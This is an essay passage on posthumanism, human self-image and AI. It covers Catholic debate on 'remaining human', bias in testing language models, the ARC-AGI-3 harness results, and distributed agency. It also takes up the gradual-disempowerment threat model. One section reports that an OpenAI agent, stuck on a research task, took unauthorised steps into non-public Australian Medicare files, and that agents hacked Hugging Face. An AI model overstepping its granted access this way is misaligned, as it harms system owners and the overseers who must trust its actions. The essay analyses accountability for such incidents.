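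This is a good argument against wanting to overcome *every* limit, but a much weaker one against overcoming some of them. The posthumans Bostrom describes have indefinitely long, healthy lives and far greater intelligence, but they could still lose people they loved or need help, and so could still learn compassion.

Posthumans' power to control their own emotions is more troubling. Someone who could switch off her distress whenever a friend suffered might well stop visiting him. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* criticises him for imagining a posthuman world without discussing the warnings against it in the work of Aurel Kolnai, a philosopher who wrote about how people experience dignity as a quality. Someone following Kolnai might worry that some of this dignity lies in how people bear what they can't change. But people who take medicine for depression don't usually become indifferent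 to their friends, and many find it easier to help them. Whether emotional control would damage compassion would depend on how people used it.

The argument from limits also gives no reason to think that only humans could depend on one another or feel compassion. Elephants depend on one another and seem to comfort those in distress. An artificial person might also learn compassion if it could lose something it cared about.

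### Remaining human or becoming something else

Delio, a Franciscan sister, objects to Leo's conclusion in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (National Catholic Reporter, June 2026). She shares his concern for workers and his view that technology isn't neutral, but she calls "remain" the most revealing word in the encyclical. She argues that telling people to remain human assumes that what a human is has already been settled, and she thinks this answer is too small.

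Delio prefers the verb "become", which she takes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard thought that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness, and that human minds are converging into a sphere of shared thought, the *noosphere*. Delio calls his position ultrahumanism. A transhumanist uses technology to perfect or escape the individual body, whereas an ultrahumanist hopes technology will draw people together into a deeper common life. Teilhard believed this convergence leads to Christ, so Delio does not fear a threshold at which humanity surpasses itself.

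In the longer version of her essay, published by the Center for Christogenesis, she adds an argument from evolution: "We are ourselves what an earlier form became when it surpassed itself." This is true, and it refutes the view that the human species has always existed in its present form. But no earlier ape had a duty to become human, and past changes in species don't show that people should now change their own. Land also argued from what evolution produces to what we should want, though he looked forward to something very different.

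Delio seems unfair to Catholic teaching when she says that it treats the human person as a finished essence. The Commission says that identity is both a gift and a task, and that nobody comes into existence fully defined. It compares the task to sewing a tailor-made suit rather than putting on a uniform. Also, "remain" doesn't have to mean "stay the same". A couple who promise to remain faithful for fifty years will change a great deal, and will probably need to change to keep that promise.

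The Commission says that God's salvation involves a "full surpassing" of humanity, provided this means that he takes up, purifies and recreates what is human and doesn't replace it. So Leo must be objecting to people who try to surpass humanity through their own technology, or who think that the result would be worth more than the people it left behind. He can't mean that nothing may do anything better than a human, since calculators already do arithmetic better, or, as a Catholic, that humanity must never rise above its present state.

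That leaves a real disagreement with Delio, who thinks that God may work through the technology. But she also says that what humanity becomes should show greater love and not mere complexity, and Teilhard warned that if minds converged without love, the result would be a totalitarian mass. Leo would hardly disagree with the standard of greater love. If a company offered to link people's thoughts together, that standard would help them decide more than being told to "remain human" or to "become". They could ask whether those who joined still cared for relatives who had refused, and whether anyone who joined could leave.

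## Whether a human-centred self-image stops people recognising other intelligence

The obstruction claim is that people overlook other minds because they want humans to be special. Psychologists can test this causal claim. Plenty of people have underrated an animal or a machine, but it is much harder to show that this desire was the reason.

### A fourth blow to human pride

In a 1917 essay, Freud named three blows that science had dealt to human narcissism: Copernicus's discovery that the earth is not at the centre of the universe, Darwin's theory of evolution, and his own discovery that the ego "is not master in its own house". Herbrechter extends the idea to Marx and Nietzsche. The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski adds another blow in *Die vierte Kränkung* (roughly, "the fourth blow", 2026). According to a columnist in Mint, Safranski thinks intelligence can no longer make humans special,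 because machines will outdo us in many intellectual fields, if not all. The blow hurts more because we made the machines ourselves.

*Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (2026) also presents AI as the latest challenge to humanity's central place, after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. In *The fourth humiliation*, an essayist on the forum LessWrong says humanity's self-love now rests on the belief that our intelligence is exceptional.

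Freud's story isn't yet evidence. He told it to explain why people resisted psychoanalysis, which he thought had hurt their pride. But some resisted only because they thought he hadn't proved his case, and pride can make someone reject a false theory as easily as a true one.

The example of Copernicus is also weaker than it looks, because his critics had a good astronomical objection. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly against the others over a year, and nobody measured such a shift until 1838. Not everyone considered the centre of the universe a place of honour, either. Pico did, but others saw the earth as the sump where the universe's filth collects, a view Galileo promised to disprove.

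*Narcissistic Depressive Technoscience*, in The New Atlantis, instead attributes grandiosity to people who believe they have a godlike power to create artificial minds. If pride can explain both why people deny that machines think and why they hope to build machines that do, we can't infer pride from either the denial or the hope.

Safranski's reaction fits poorly with the claim that a human-centred self-image stops people recognising other intelligence. He accepts that machines are intelligent, but says people were wrong to base their special place on intelligence, because that place depends on *Geist*, or spirit, which requires consciousness and an inner life. The columnist fairly objects that Safranski presumes machines can never become conscious. But even if Safranski is protecting human pride by basing it on *Geist* instead, he still recognises the machines' intelligence.

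### Tests that did not fit the animal

The primatologist Frans de Waal used the word *anthropodenial* for blindness to the humanlike traits of other animals, or to the animal-like traits of humans. He thought many scientists were so worried about *anthropomorphism*, or crediting other things with human traits, that they made the opposite mistake.

In *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016), de Waal describes how gibbons got a reputation for being dim. They did worse than other primates in experiments that required them to pull strings laid on a flat surface. In the 1960s the American primatologist Benjamin Beck recognised that gibbons, which swing through trees by their long, hooked fingers, have trouble picking up anything that lies flat. When he raised the strings to shoulder height, the gibbons did as well as other apes.

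The old test failed to reveal the gibbons' ability because it suited hands like ours. But it also suited the hands of several other primates, and an experimenter who wanted to protect human pride would have had no reason to favour them over gibbons. The experimenters seem to have overlooked that gibbons' hands are different.

A better test can also lower people's opinion of an animal's intelligence. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst made sure the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans got nearly everything wrong. The horse had been watching for tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number.

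De Waal had a good reason to expect minds like ours in apes. Humans and chimpanzees share ancestors, so if members of both species comfort a friend who has lost a fight, the simplest guess is that they have similar feelings. This reasoning doesn't extend to language models, which resemble people in conversation because developers trained them on what people have written. A model may produce a touching letter of condolence because its training data contained thousands of such letters. Someone who wants more evidence from a model than from a chimpanzee isn't necessarily guilty of anthropodenial.

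### Judging language models by human tests

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers have made mistakes about language models rather like the one about gibbons. They distinguish *performance*, how well a system does on a task, from *competence*, what it could do under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who panics may perform badly despite having it. Psychologists check for both possibilities in people, but researchers who test language models almost always check only for good performance without competence.

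Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. For example, a researcher can test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by checking directly which one it treats as more probable. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the direct check often gave better results. Answering the question also requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill.

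Unequal test conditions can mislead researchers too. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

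Other people see a model succeed at a task and still deny that it has the ability, because it doesn't work as a human would. Millière and Rathkopf call this *mechanistic chauvinism*. A program that has only memorised a table of sums can't add, because it has no answer for a sum outside the table, but one with a general method can, even if no human uses that method. This partly answers Guest's objection to benchmark scores. She is right that you can't tell a model's method from its score, but the method may be good even if it is unfamiliar.

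Blaming the test could become an excuse for any failure. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did much worse, which suggested that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces a model to count letters, which models do badly without a tool. This reply is better than a vague complaint about unfairness because it can be tested. If a model still fails when it has a tool that counts for it, trouble with counting can't explain the failure.

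None of this suggests wounded pride. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers are overcorrecting for anthropomorphism, out of a reasonable wish not to credit models with too much. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, go further and count the use of tests designed for humans as an anthropomorphic assumption. A researcher who gives a model a human exam has assumed that it resembles a human candidate. That assumption can lead her to underrate the model, because if it fails for a reason that would never affect a person, she may conclude that it can't think at all.

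One objection is that researchers have to measure models against humans, because humans are the only undisputed example of creatures that think in language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start from human abilities, but they think these should serve as a initial list of what to look for, to be revised as researchers learn how models work. Even Davidson, who doubted that there could be a mind nobody could interpret, did not require a mind's inner workings to match ours.

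### One model with two scores

ARC Prize, an American foundation, designs puzzles to compare machines with people. Its ARC-AGI-3 test is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and make a plan. The score depends partly on how many moves a model needs compared with human players. Testers connect the model to the games through a program called a *harness*, which also controls how much the model can remember from one move to the next.

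In September 2026 the foundation published results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for the model, which preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. Those two results came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap was large at every setting:

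| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's staff had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game grew long. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

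A human player of one of these games remembers why she went left three moves ago even if she never planned to write it down, but a model under the Standard harness may not. The harness can therefore create the kind of auxiliary problem that Millière and Rathkopf describe, and each score measures the model and its harness together.

The 99.9 per cent score isn't necessarily the true one. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare every company's models under the same conditions, and it expects a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games that way. But someone who wanted to use Astra at work would care more about how well it does with its maker's own features.

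The gap between the scores is also not evidence of prejudice, because a designer who feared clever machines and one who only wanted a fair contest between companies could have written the same harness. ARC Prize published both scores and admitted it had been wrong to expect that humans would keep their lead in needing fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

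When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a machine had general intelligence. It now plans new kinds of test, which might look like raising the standard because a machine has met it. To show that ARC Prize had changed its standard unfairly, however, a critic would have to find a result that it had promised to accept and then rejected.

Some people made mistakes in the machine's favour. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models had used different harnesses. TNW admits its own launch coverage did the same.

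The comparison with humans can also mislead. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, but ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all of the games might suggest that an ordinary person would score 100 per cent. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term *anthropofabulation* for defining a mental ability by the human version and then exaggerating how good humans are at it. Such exaggeration is closer to a human-centred self-image than anything in the design of the harness, though careless phrasing can produce it too.

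### Which traits people call essentially human

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the psychologist Benoît Monin and his doctoral student Erik Santoro became interested in wounded pride when a computer program was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people discussing the program sounded defensive and soon turned to what it couldn't do. They wondered whether people would change their idea of what it means to be human to keep a difference between themselves and the machines.

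Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 participants. They first asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of twenty things. People saw a small gap for ten of them, including using logic, using language and remembering things, and a much larger gap for the other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to humour, morality, love and the other traits that machines seemed to lack. In a later study, people reacted the same way when the researchers merely mentioned that AI was advancing.

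Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would play down logic, language and the other traits they shared with machines, but this didn't happen. That matters a good deal for the claim that a human-centred self-image stops people recognising other intelligence. People who learned that machines were catching up in logic still thought logic was important, and the researchers didn't report that anyone became less willing to admit that machines could reason logically.

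It is also unclear whether the participants were being defensive. "Essential to being human" could mean "necessary for a human life" or "what sets humans apart". Someone who understood it in the second way and had just read about clever machines would be answering the question correctly if she rated love higher than before, since logic no longer sets humans apart.

A later experiment seems to point the other way. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that after exposure to language models, people considered mental attributes less unique to humans and rated their own minds more highly. These results are compatible with the earlier experiment's, since people can think a trait essential to humans without thinking it unique to them, as they do with breathing. But they are hard to reconcile with the assumption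 that human pride must lead people to deny mental traits to others.

Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In their later summary, they ask whether people who use such tools every day would still feel threatened. No direct replication seems to have appeared, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to people in 2026.

### Pictures, poems and slogans

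Experiments on art come closer to testing the obstruction claim, because researchers can keep the work the same and change only what people believe about its maker. *Defending humankind*, by Millet, Buehler and colleagues, reports four such experiments with 1,708 participants. People liked the same artwork less when they thought an AI had made it. They also thought it was less creative, especially if they believed strongly that only humans can be creative.

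That belief is a human-centred self-image, and it was associated with lower ratings, which is evidence for the obstruction claim but does not show that pride was the cause. Anyone who believes only humans can be creative will call a machine's picture uncreative to be consistent, whether or not the picture hurts their pride. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) notes that the researchers did not establish why people with this belief rated the AI's work lower, and that all the participants came from two Western countries.

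People can also think less of a work because of who made it when the maker is human. In 1937 the Dutch art historian Abraham Bredius praised *The Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer. After the war Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it, and it lost most of its reputation. People often care who made a painting, what they were trying to do and how much work it took. In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues found that people liked a poem better when they thought the poet had spent eighteen hours on it instead of four. If people assume that an AI made a picture in seconds, they might like it less because it took so little effort.

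Later work suggests that the penalty itself is real. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (2025) cites at least eight studies in which people appreciated art less when they attributed it to AI. In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) reports that researchers have found a similar penalty for creative writing and that it is very hard to remove.

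In a preregistered experiment reported in *When AI Does the Work* (Milanova and Wang, 2026), 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands evaluated slogans for a public health campaign. Some were told that an AI had written the slogans, and others that a human professional had. The slogans were the same in both cases, but people who thought an AI had written them found the task less meaningful. They may have felt this way without underrating the AI. A woman might think a slogan excellent and still care less about judging it if no one had worked on it, much as she might enjoy a birthday message less after learning that her brother's phone had sent it automatically.

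Experiments with robots are also consistent with people feeling threatened by a robot without denying what it can do. Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck (2017) showed people videos of robots. Those who believed the robots were autonomous found them more threatening to jobs, safety and human uniqueness than those who saw non-autonomous robots, and were more opposed to research on robots. Francesco Ferrari and colleagues (2016) found that people felt their human distinctiveness was most threatened by the robots that looked most human.

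These results show that people feel something like wounded pride. But the participants who felt most threatened were those who had reason to credit the robots with greater abilities. A person who thinks a robot only follows a script has little to fear from its independence. If a human-centred self-image stopped people recognising other intelligence, the threat would have to make them deny the abilities they had just accepted. In the experiments, it made them want less research instead. They may have accepted what the robots could do but opposed giving them power.

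### Seeing more mind than there is

People have been crediting computers with too much intelligence since the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what users typed into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private.

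Estimates of how far people attribute feelings to chatbots depend heavily on how researchers ask. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT on a scale from having no experience at all to clearly having it. About two thirds chose a rating above the bottom of the scale. Those who chose one just above the bottom allowed only a slight possibility of experience, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of Americans think ChatGPT has feelings. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings.

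In other studies, people were much less willing to attribute feelings to AI. For *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated a range of AI systems, animals and objects. They considered ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, but held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about thinking and experience. They rated ChatGPT better at thinking than infants, animals and robots, though not adults, and less capable of experience than anything else except robots. Ratings were the same whether news stories described the system in human terms or as a computer.

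Stone's participants readily accepted that a machine can think, and they ranked ChatGPT's thinking above that of every animal on the list. This would be strange if human pride generally stopped people from recognising intelligence. They did not accept that ChatGPT can feel, but nobody knows how to check whether a chatbot feels anything, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they were prejudiced or right.

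The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, surveyed a total of 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023 about the moral standing of AI. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues found that people became more willing to attribute minds to machines between the two surveys. In 2023 one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. That year 69 per cent also wanted to ban sentient AI, and 63 per cent wanted to ban AI smarter than humans. People who want to ban sentient AI may well believe that engineers could build it, so their opposition is no sign that they consider such minds impossible.

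In Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth blames human-centred thinking for the opposite mistake of attributing too many human qualities to AI. Many people believe that mind, language and intelligence bring humans closer to God than other animals are. So when a program talks fluently, they find it easy to assume that it has the other qualities they value in themselves. Seth points out that people identify much less with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because it doesn't talk.

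If Seth is right, believing in human uniqueness could lead a person to think that a chatbot has an inner life and an octopus doesn't. The self-image would distort her judgement, as the obstruction claim requires, but it would make her overrate some beings as well as underrate others. Simondon similarly expected people who saw machines as strangers to swing between hostility and adoration, though he blamed their ignorance of machines. Stone's results only partly support Seth, since his participants rated ChatGPT above animals for thinking but below them for feeling.

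People who see too much mind in machines may also come to see one another as less human. The experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization* suggest that people attribute a humanlike mind to machines that show social and emotional abilities, and then judge real people to be less human and treat them worse. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes one experiment in which participants took a more dehumanising view of people after seeing an emotional, dancing robot. The effect reversed when the researchers added that the robot could see infrared and X-rays. Participants apparently saw people as more like the robot when it resembled them, and less like it when it clearly didn't. This gives some support to Bender's fear about treating programs as human.

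In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) argues that people may also misjudge themselves by noticing that language models talk like humans and inferring that humans must think like language models. This would be a bad inference even if language models were very intelligent, because different processes can produce similar sentences. Someone who made it would have at least partly given up a human-centred self-image but would still have a false belief about minds.

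### How to tell defensiveness from justified doubt

A survey that asks only for people's opinions of a program can't distinguish denial based on evidence from denial based on pride. One person may deny that a program can add because she has watched it fail at sums it hadn't memorised, and another because she dislikes the idea that it can do what she does. To tell them apart, a study would have to vary the threat to people's pride while keeping the evidence the same, and ask about an ability that someone can check.

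Suppose engineers prepare a hundred programs that have learned a general method of addition and a hundred that have only memorised answers, a contrast taken from Millière and Rathkopf. Participants see a sample of each program's work, including some sums that were new to it, and decide whether it can really add. They earn money for each correct verdict. Beforehand, half of the participants, chosen at random, read an article saying that machines are overtaking humanity, while the other half read an unthreatening article about machines. Both articles contain the same information about how good machines are at arithmetic.

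Three possible results might look like this:

| Participants | Real adders accepted, out of 100 | Memorisers accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 80 | 30 |
| Threat, and more defensive | 63 | 15 |
| Threat, and more careful | 80 | 10 |

The participants in the middle row accept fewer memorisers, but they also reject many programs that can add. Psychologists distinguish a better ability to tell the programs apart from a general reluctance to accept them with a measure of sensitivity called *d′*, calculated as z(*H*) − z(*F*). *H* is the share of real adders that people accept, *F* is the share of memorisers they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. With no threat, *d′* is about 1.4. In the defensive case it is still about 1.4, so these people are only harder to convince, though they might say that they have become more careful. In the careful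 case, *d′* rises to about 2.1, because people catch more memorisers without rejecting more real adders.

People can have good reasons to demand more proof. Hospital managers, for example, should do so if a mistaken yes would lead the hospital to use a faulty program. But the threatening article in this experiment gives nobody such a reason, because it changes neither the evidence nor the reward for a correct answer.

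The researchers would also need a comparison with humans, so they could show other participants the same work and attribute it to schoolchildren, some of whom had learned to add and some of whom had memorised the answers. If the article made participants equally strict with the children, it would have made them more suspicious in general. If it made them stricter only with the machines, and had the strongest effect on those who believed that reason sets humans apart, that would be good evidence for the obstruction claim.

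Researchers could test whether people demand more of something after it meets their standard for intelligence. They could ask participants at the start what a program would have to do to convince them that it is intelligent, and some programs would then do it. A participant who now asked for more might have a good reason, such as noticing that her original test was too easy. But it would be hard to explain the changes as reasonable doubt if people changed their tests more often for a machine than for a child who had passed them, and did so mainly after reading the threatening article.

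This design would not work as well for consciousness, because researchers can't sort chatbots in advance into those that feel something and those that don't. They could show that wounded pride makes people less willing to say that a chatbot has feelings, but not that it makes people less accurate. If chatbots feel nothing, the people with wounded pride would be closer to the truth, even though pride is a bad reason for their view.

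## Who acts and who answers when agency is shared with machines

Humanists usually think of an action as something a person decides on and then carries out, perhaps with a tool. This assumes a self-governing individual, which many posthumanists think was always a fiction because the things people use also shape what they want. If they are right, it is unclear who should answer for something that people and machines bring about together but nobody chose.

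### Guns, speed bumps and airlines

In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), the French sociologist Bruno Latour attributes a shooting to the shooter and the gun together. He rejects both the claim of American gun-control campaigners that guns kill people and the National Rifle Association's reply that people do. In his account, a man who only wanted to hurt someone may want to kill once he has a gun in his hand, and the gun is no longer the harmless object it was in the drawer. Latour calls anything that contributes to an action, human or not, an *actant*, and concludes that action is "a property of associated entities".

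He says the same of flying, which takes airports, launch pads and ticket counters as well as pilots: "Boeing 747s do not fly, airlines fly." People can also hand an action over to a thing. A university that wants drivers to slow down near students can build a speed bump. Drivers who don't care about the students will then slow down to protect their suspension, at any hour and long after the engineers have left.

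Latour wants to stop dividing the world into subjects who act and objects that are acted on, though he doesn't claim that speed bumps have minds. But he goes too far when he says that purposes belong to institutions rather than to humans or objects. A woman who turns back on a walk because she is tired has a purpose of her own, even if other people made the path and her boots.

### Hayles on cognition without consciousness

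Hayles, who criticised the idea of a mind without a body, differs from Latour in separating things capable of cognition from things that aren't. A speed bump changes what drivers do, but it can't take account of anything. In *Cognitive Assemblages* (2016), she defines cognition broadly as using information to make choices within a context, which needn't involve consciousness. A driver may brake before she has noticed the child at the kerb, because her brain has recognised a pattern and responded to it. Hayles calls this *nonconscious cognition*. She also finds it in organisms that may have no consciousness, such as a bacterium that swims towards food, and in some machines.

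A *cognitive assemblage* is a network in which people and technical systems pass information and interpretations to one another. Hayles explains in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* that the network also contains energy and materials, but its "cognizers" make the decisions and direct the rest. In *Can computers create meaning* (2019), she objects to assumptions that make humans "the sole possessors of agency, value, and cognition".

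In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) extends this into what she calls an integrated cognitive framework, which covers humans, other living things and some computational media, including AI. She blames human hubris for much of the present ecological crisis and wants people to rethink what they mean by agency and control.

### A van and a low bridge

Suppose a woman is delivering furniture in a town she doesn't know. Her phone's navigation app suggests a lane that will save six minutes, partly because data from other drivers' phones show that traffic there is moving freely. She takes the lane, and her van hits a low bridge. The map didn't include the bridge's height, a hedge had grown over the council's warning sign, and her employer fines drivers who arrive late.

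Latour and Hayles can explain much of this. The driver chose the route, but only from a short list that the software had ranked by speed. Her goal also changed on the way, from delivering a wardrobe to keeping up with an arrival time on a screen. The phone and the bridge both contributed to the crash, but Hayles counts only the phone as a cognizer because it used information to select a route. An investigator who considered only the driver's mistake would leave the map and the hedge as they were, and another van might hit the bridge.

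However, the council still needs to know who will pay for the bridge. Describing an action as distributed doesn't tell anyone who must explain it, repair the damage or stop it from happening again. To work that out, we need to separate three relations that a person or thing can have to an event:

- *Causing* it means making a difference to whether or how it happens.
- *Controlling* it means being able to change or stop it.
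- *Being answerable* for it means owing other people an explanation, and perhaps repair and a change of conduct.

The hedge helped cause the crash but controlled nothing. The drivers whose phones supplied the traffic data also helped cause it, but they are not to blame. The woman controlled the van, but only the mapping company could correct the map for everyone. Her employer may have to pay even if he did nothing wrong, because the law often makes employers liable for mistakes their staff make at work.

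Latour writes that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants". This is true if he means that they all helped to cause the action. But a gun, for example, can't explain itself or compensate anybody, so it can't share in answering for what happened. If everyone has a share, each may also blame the others.

The opposite danger, that a person is blamed for a failure in an automated system she barely controlled, is just as real. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. The mapping company could treat the driver this way by saying that she should have been watching the road. Her best defence is a distributed account, which includes the parts played by the map, the hedge and the fines.

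Latour's account can also help people find someone who can answer for a harm. He describes a speed bump as "full of engineers and chancellors and lawmakers", so if it delays an ambulance, the patient's family knows where to complain. An airline can answer too, since it has managers to speak for it, money to pay compensation and the power to change its procedures. We can therefore hold people and companies to account even if agency is distributed, but anyone who believes in distributed agency still needs a separate theory of who owes what to whom.

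### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026) reports that OpenAI was using the agent in an internal training and evaluation environment. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it took unauthorised steps. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached medical records or data about individual patients.

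The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the model accessed the files on 18 June and that OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its training after its agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney and said, "Our response here was not good enough."

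Distributed agency explains the events of June well. The task, the model, its internet connection and the portal's protection all helped to cause the breach, which OpenAI says was an accident. Hayles's version fits better than Latour's, because the model responded to an obstacle by choosing another course, which a speed bump can't do. News reports called the agent "rogue", as if it were a self-governing individual who had gone bad. The word applies the humanist picture of action to a machine and draws attention away from the company that set the task.

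The older idea that people answer for their decisions explains the delay better. From August onwards, people at OpenAI knew what had happened and could have told the Australian government. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon's explanation that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. His account shows how the organisation's habits shaped the decision to wait, but people still made that decision, and Kwon didn't blame the model for it.

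He also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. They probably should, but this is a point about causes. A householder whose weak lock helped to cause a burglary doesn't owe anybody an apology.

The Australian government had little control over the breach, because it couldn't stop something it didn't know about. Kwon agreed that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for improper contact with the internet. KBC reports that this allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. Appointing someone to watch would not be enough. Pasandi and Pasandi cite research that found rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms often fail because the oversight is badly designed.

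Someone must also be able to demand an answer. OpenAI told Australia about the breach voluntarily and chose when to do so. The Australian government is now considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and is examining whether the breach was illegal. Neither step requires deciding whether the model was the true author of its actions.

### How institutions could stop needing people

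Parliament could question OpenAI because Australians still have institutions that act for them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this kind of influence without any machine seizing power. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Markets, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
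2. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions need their labour, taxes and consent.
3. As machines become better or cheaper than people at more kinds of work, firms and governments that refuse to use them fall behind those that do.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people have fewer ways to insist.
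5. Losses in one area lead to losses in others, as when companies use their growing wealth to influence the law.

Conclusion: people could permanently lose their influence over society, though nobody had decided that they should.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Even dictators need people to staff the police and army, and those people can refuse to fire on a crowd.

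If a government gets most of its revenue from taxing wages, neglecting the country's clinics means more people fall ill and it collects less tax. Suppose that thirty years later, most of its revenue comes from a dozen companies that run automated factories and data centres. Neglecting the clinics now costs the treasury almost nothing, while a power cut at a data centre costs it a great deal. Ministers still face elections, but they have a new reason to cut power to the clinics first when electricity runs short, even though every machine involved may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

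Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the companies and giving everyone an income would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people live comfortably but decide very little, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they can no longer afford necessities. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they admit that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping the process.

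Their main historical comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so need less from their citizens. The evidence is weaker than the comparison suggests. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied many countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to produce dictatorship. Governments also pay pensions to people who no longer work. But all these states still need workers, officials and soldiers. No state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so there is no historical evidence of how such a state would treat them.

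Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating technology as if it developed by itself and society merely reacted. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as when people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI arrives, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail because customers act on what they believe.

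The Australian case gives Jedlička some support. A breach there led to a public hearing, a government taskforce and plans for new rules. In a survey reported by The Straits Times, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. But Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests. They argue that these lose their force as machines replace the people who take part. A strike by lorry drivers can stop a country today, but it would achieve nothing once the lorries drove themselves. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while institutions still need them.

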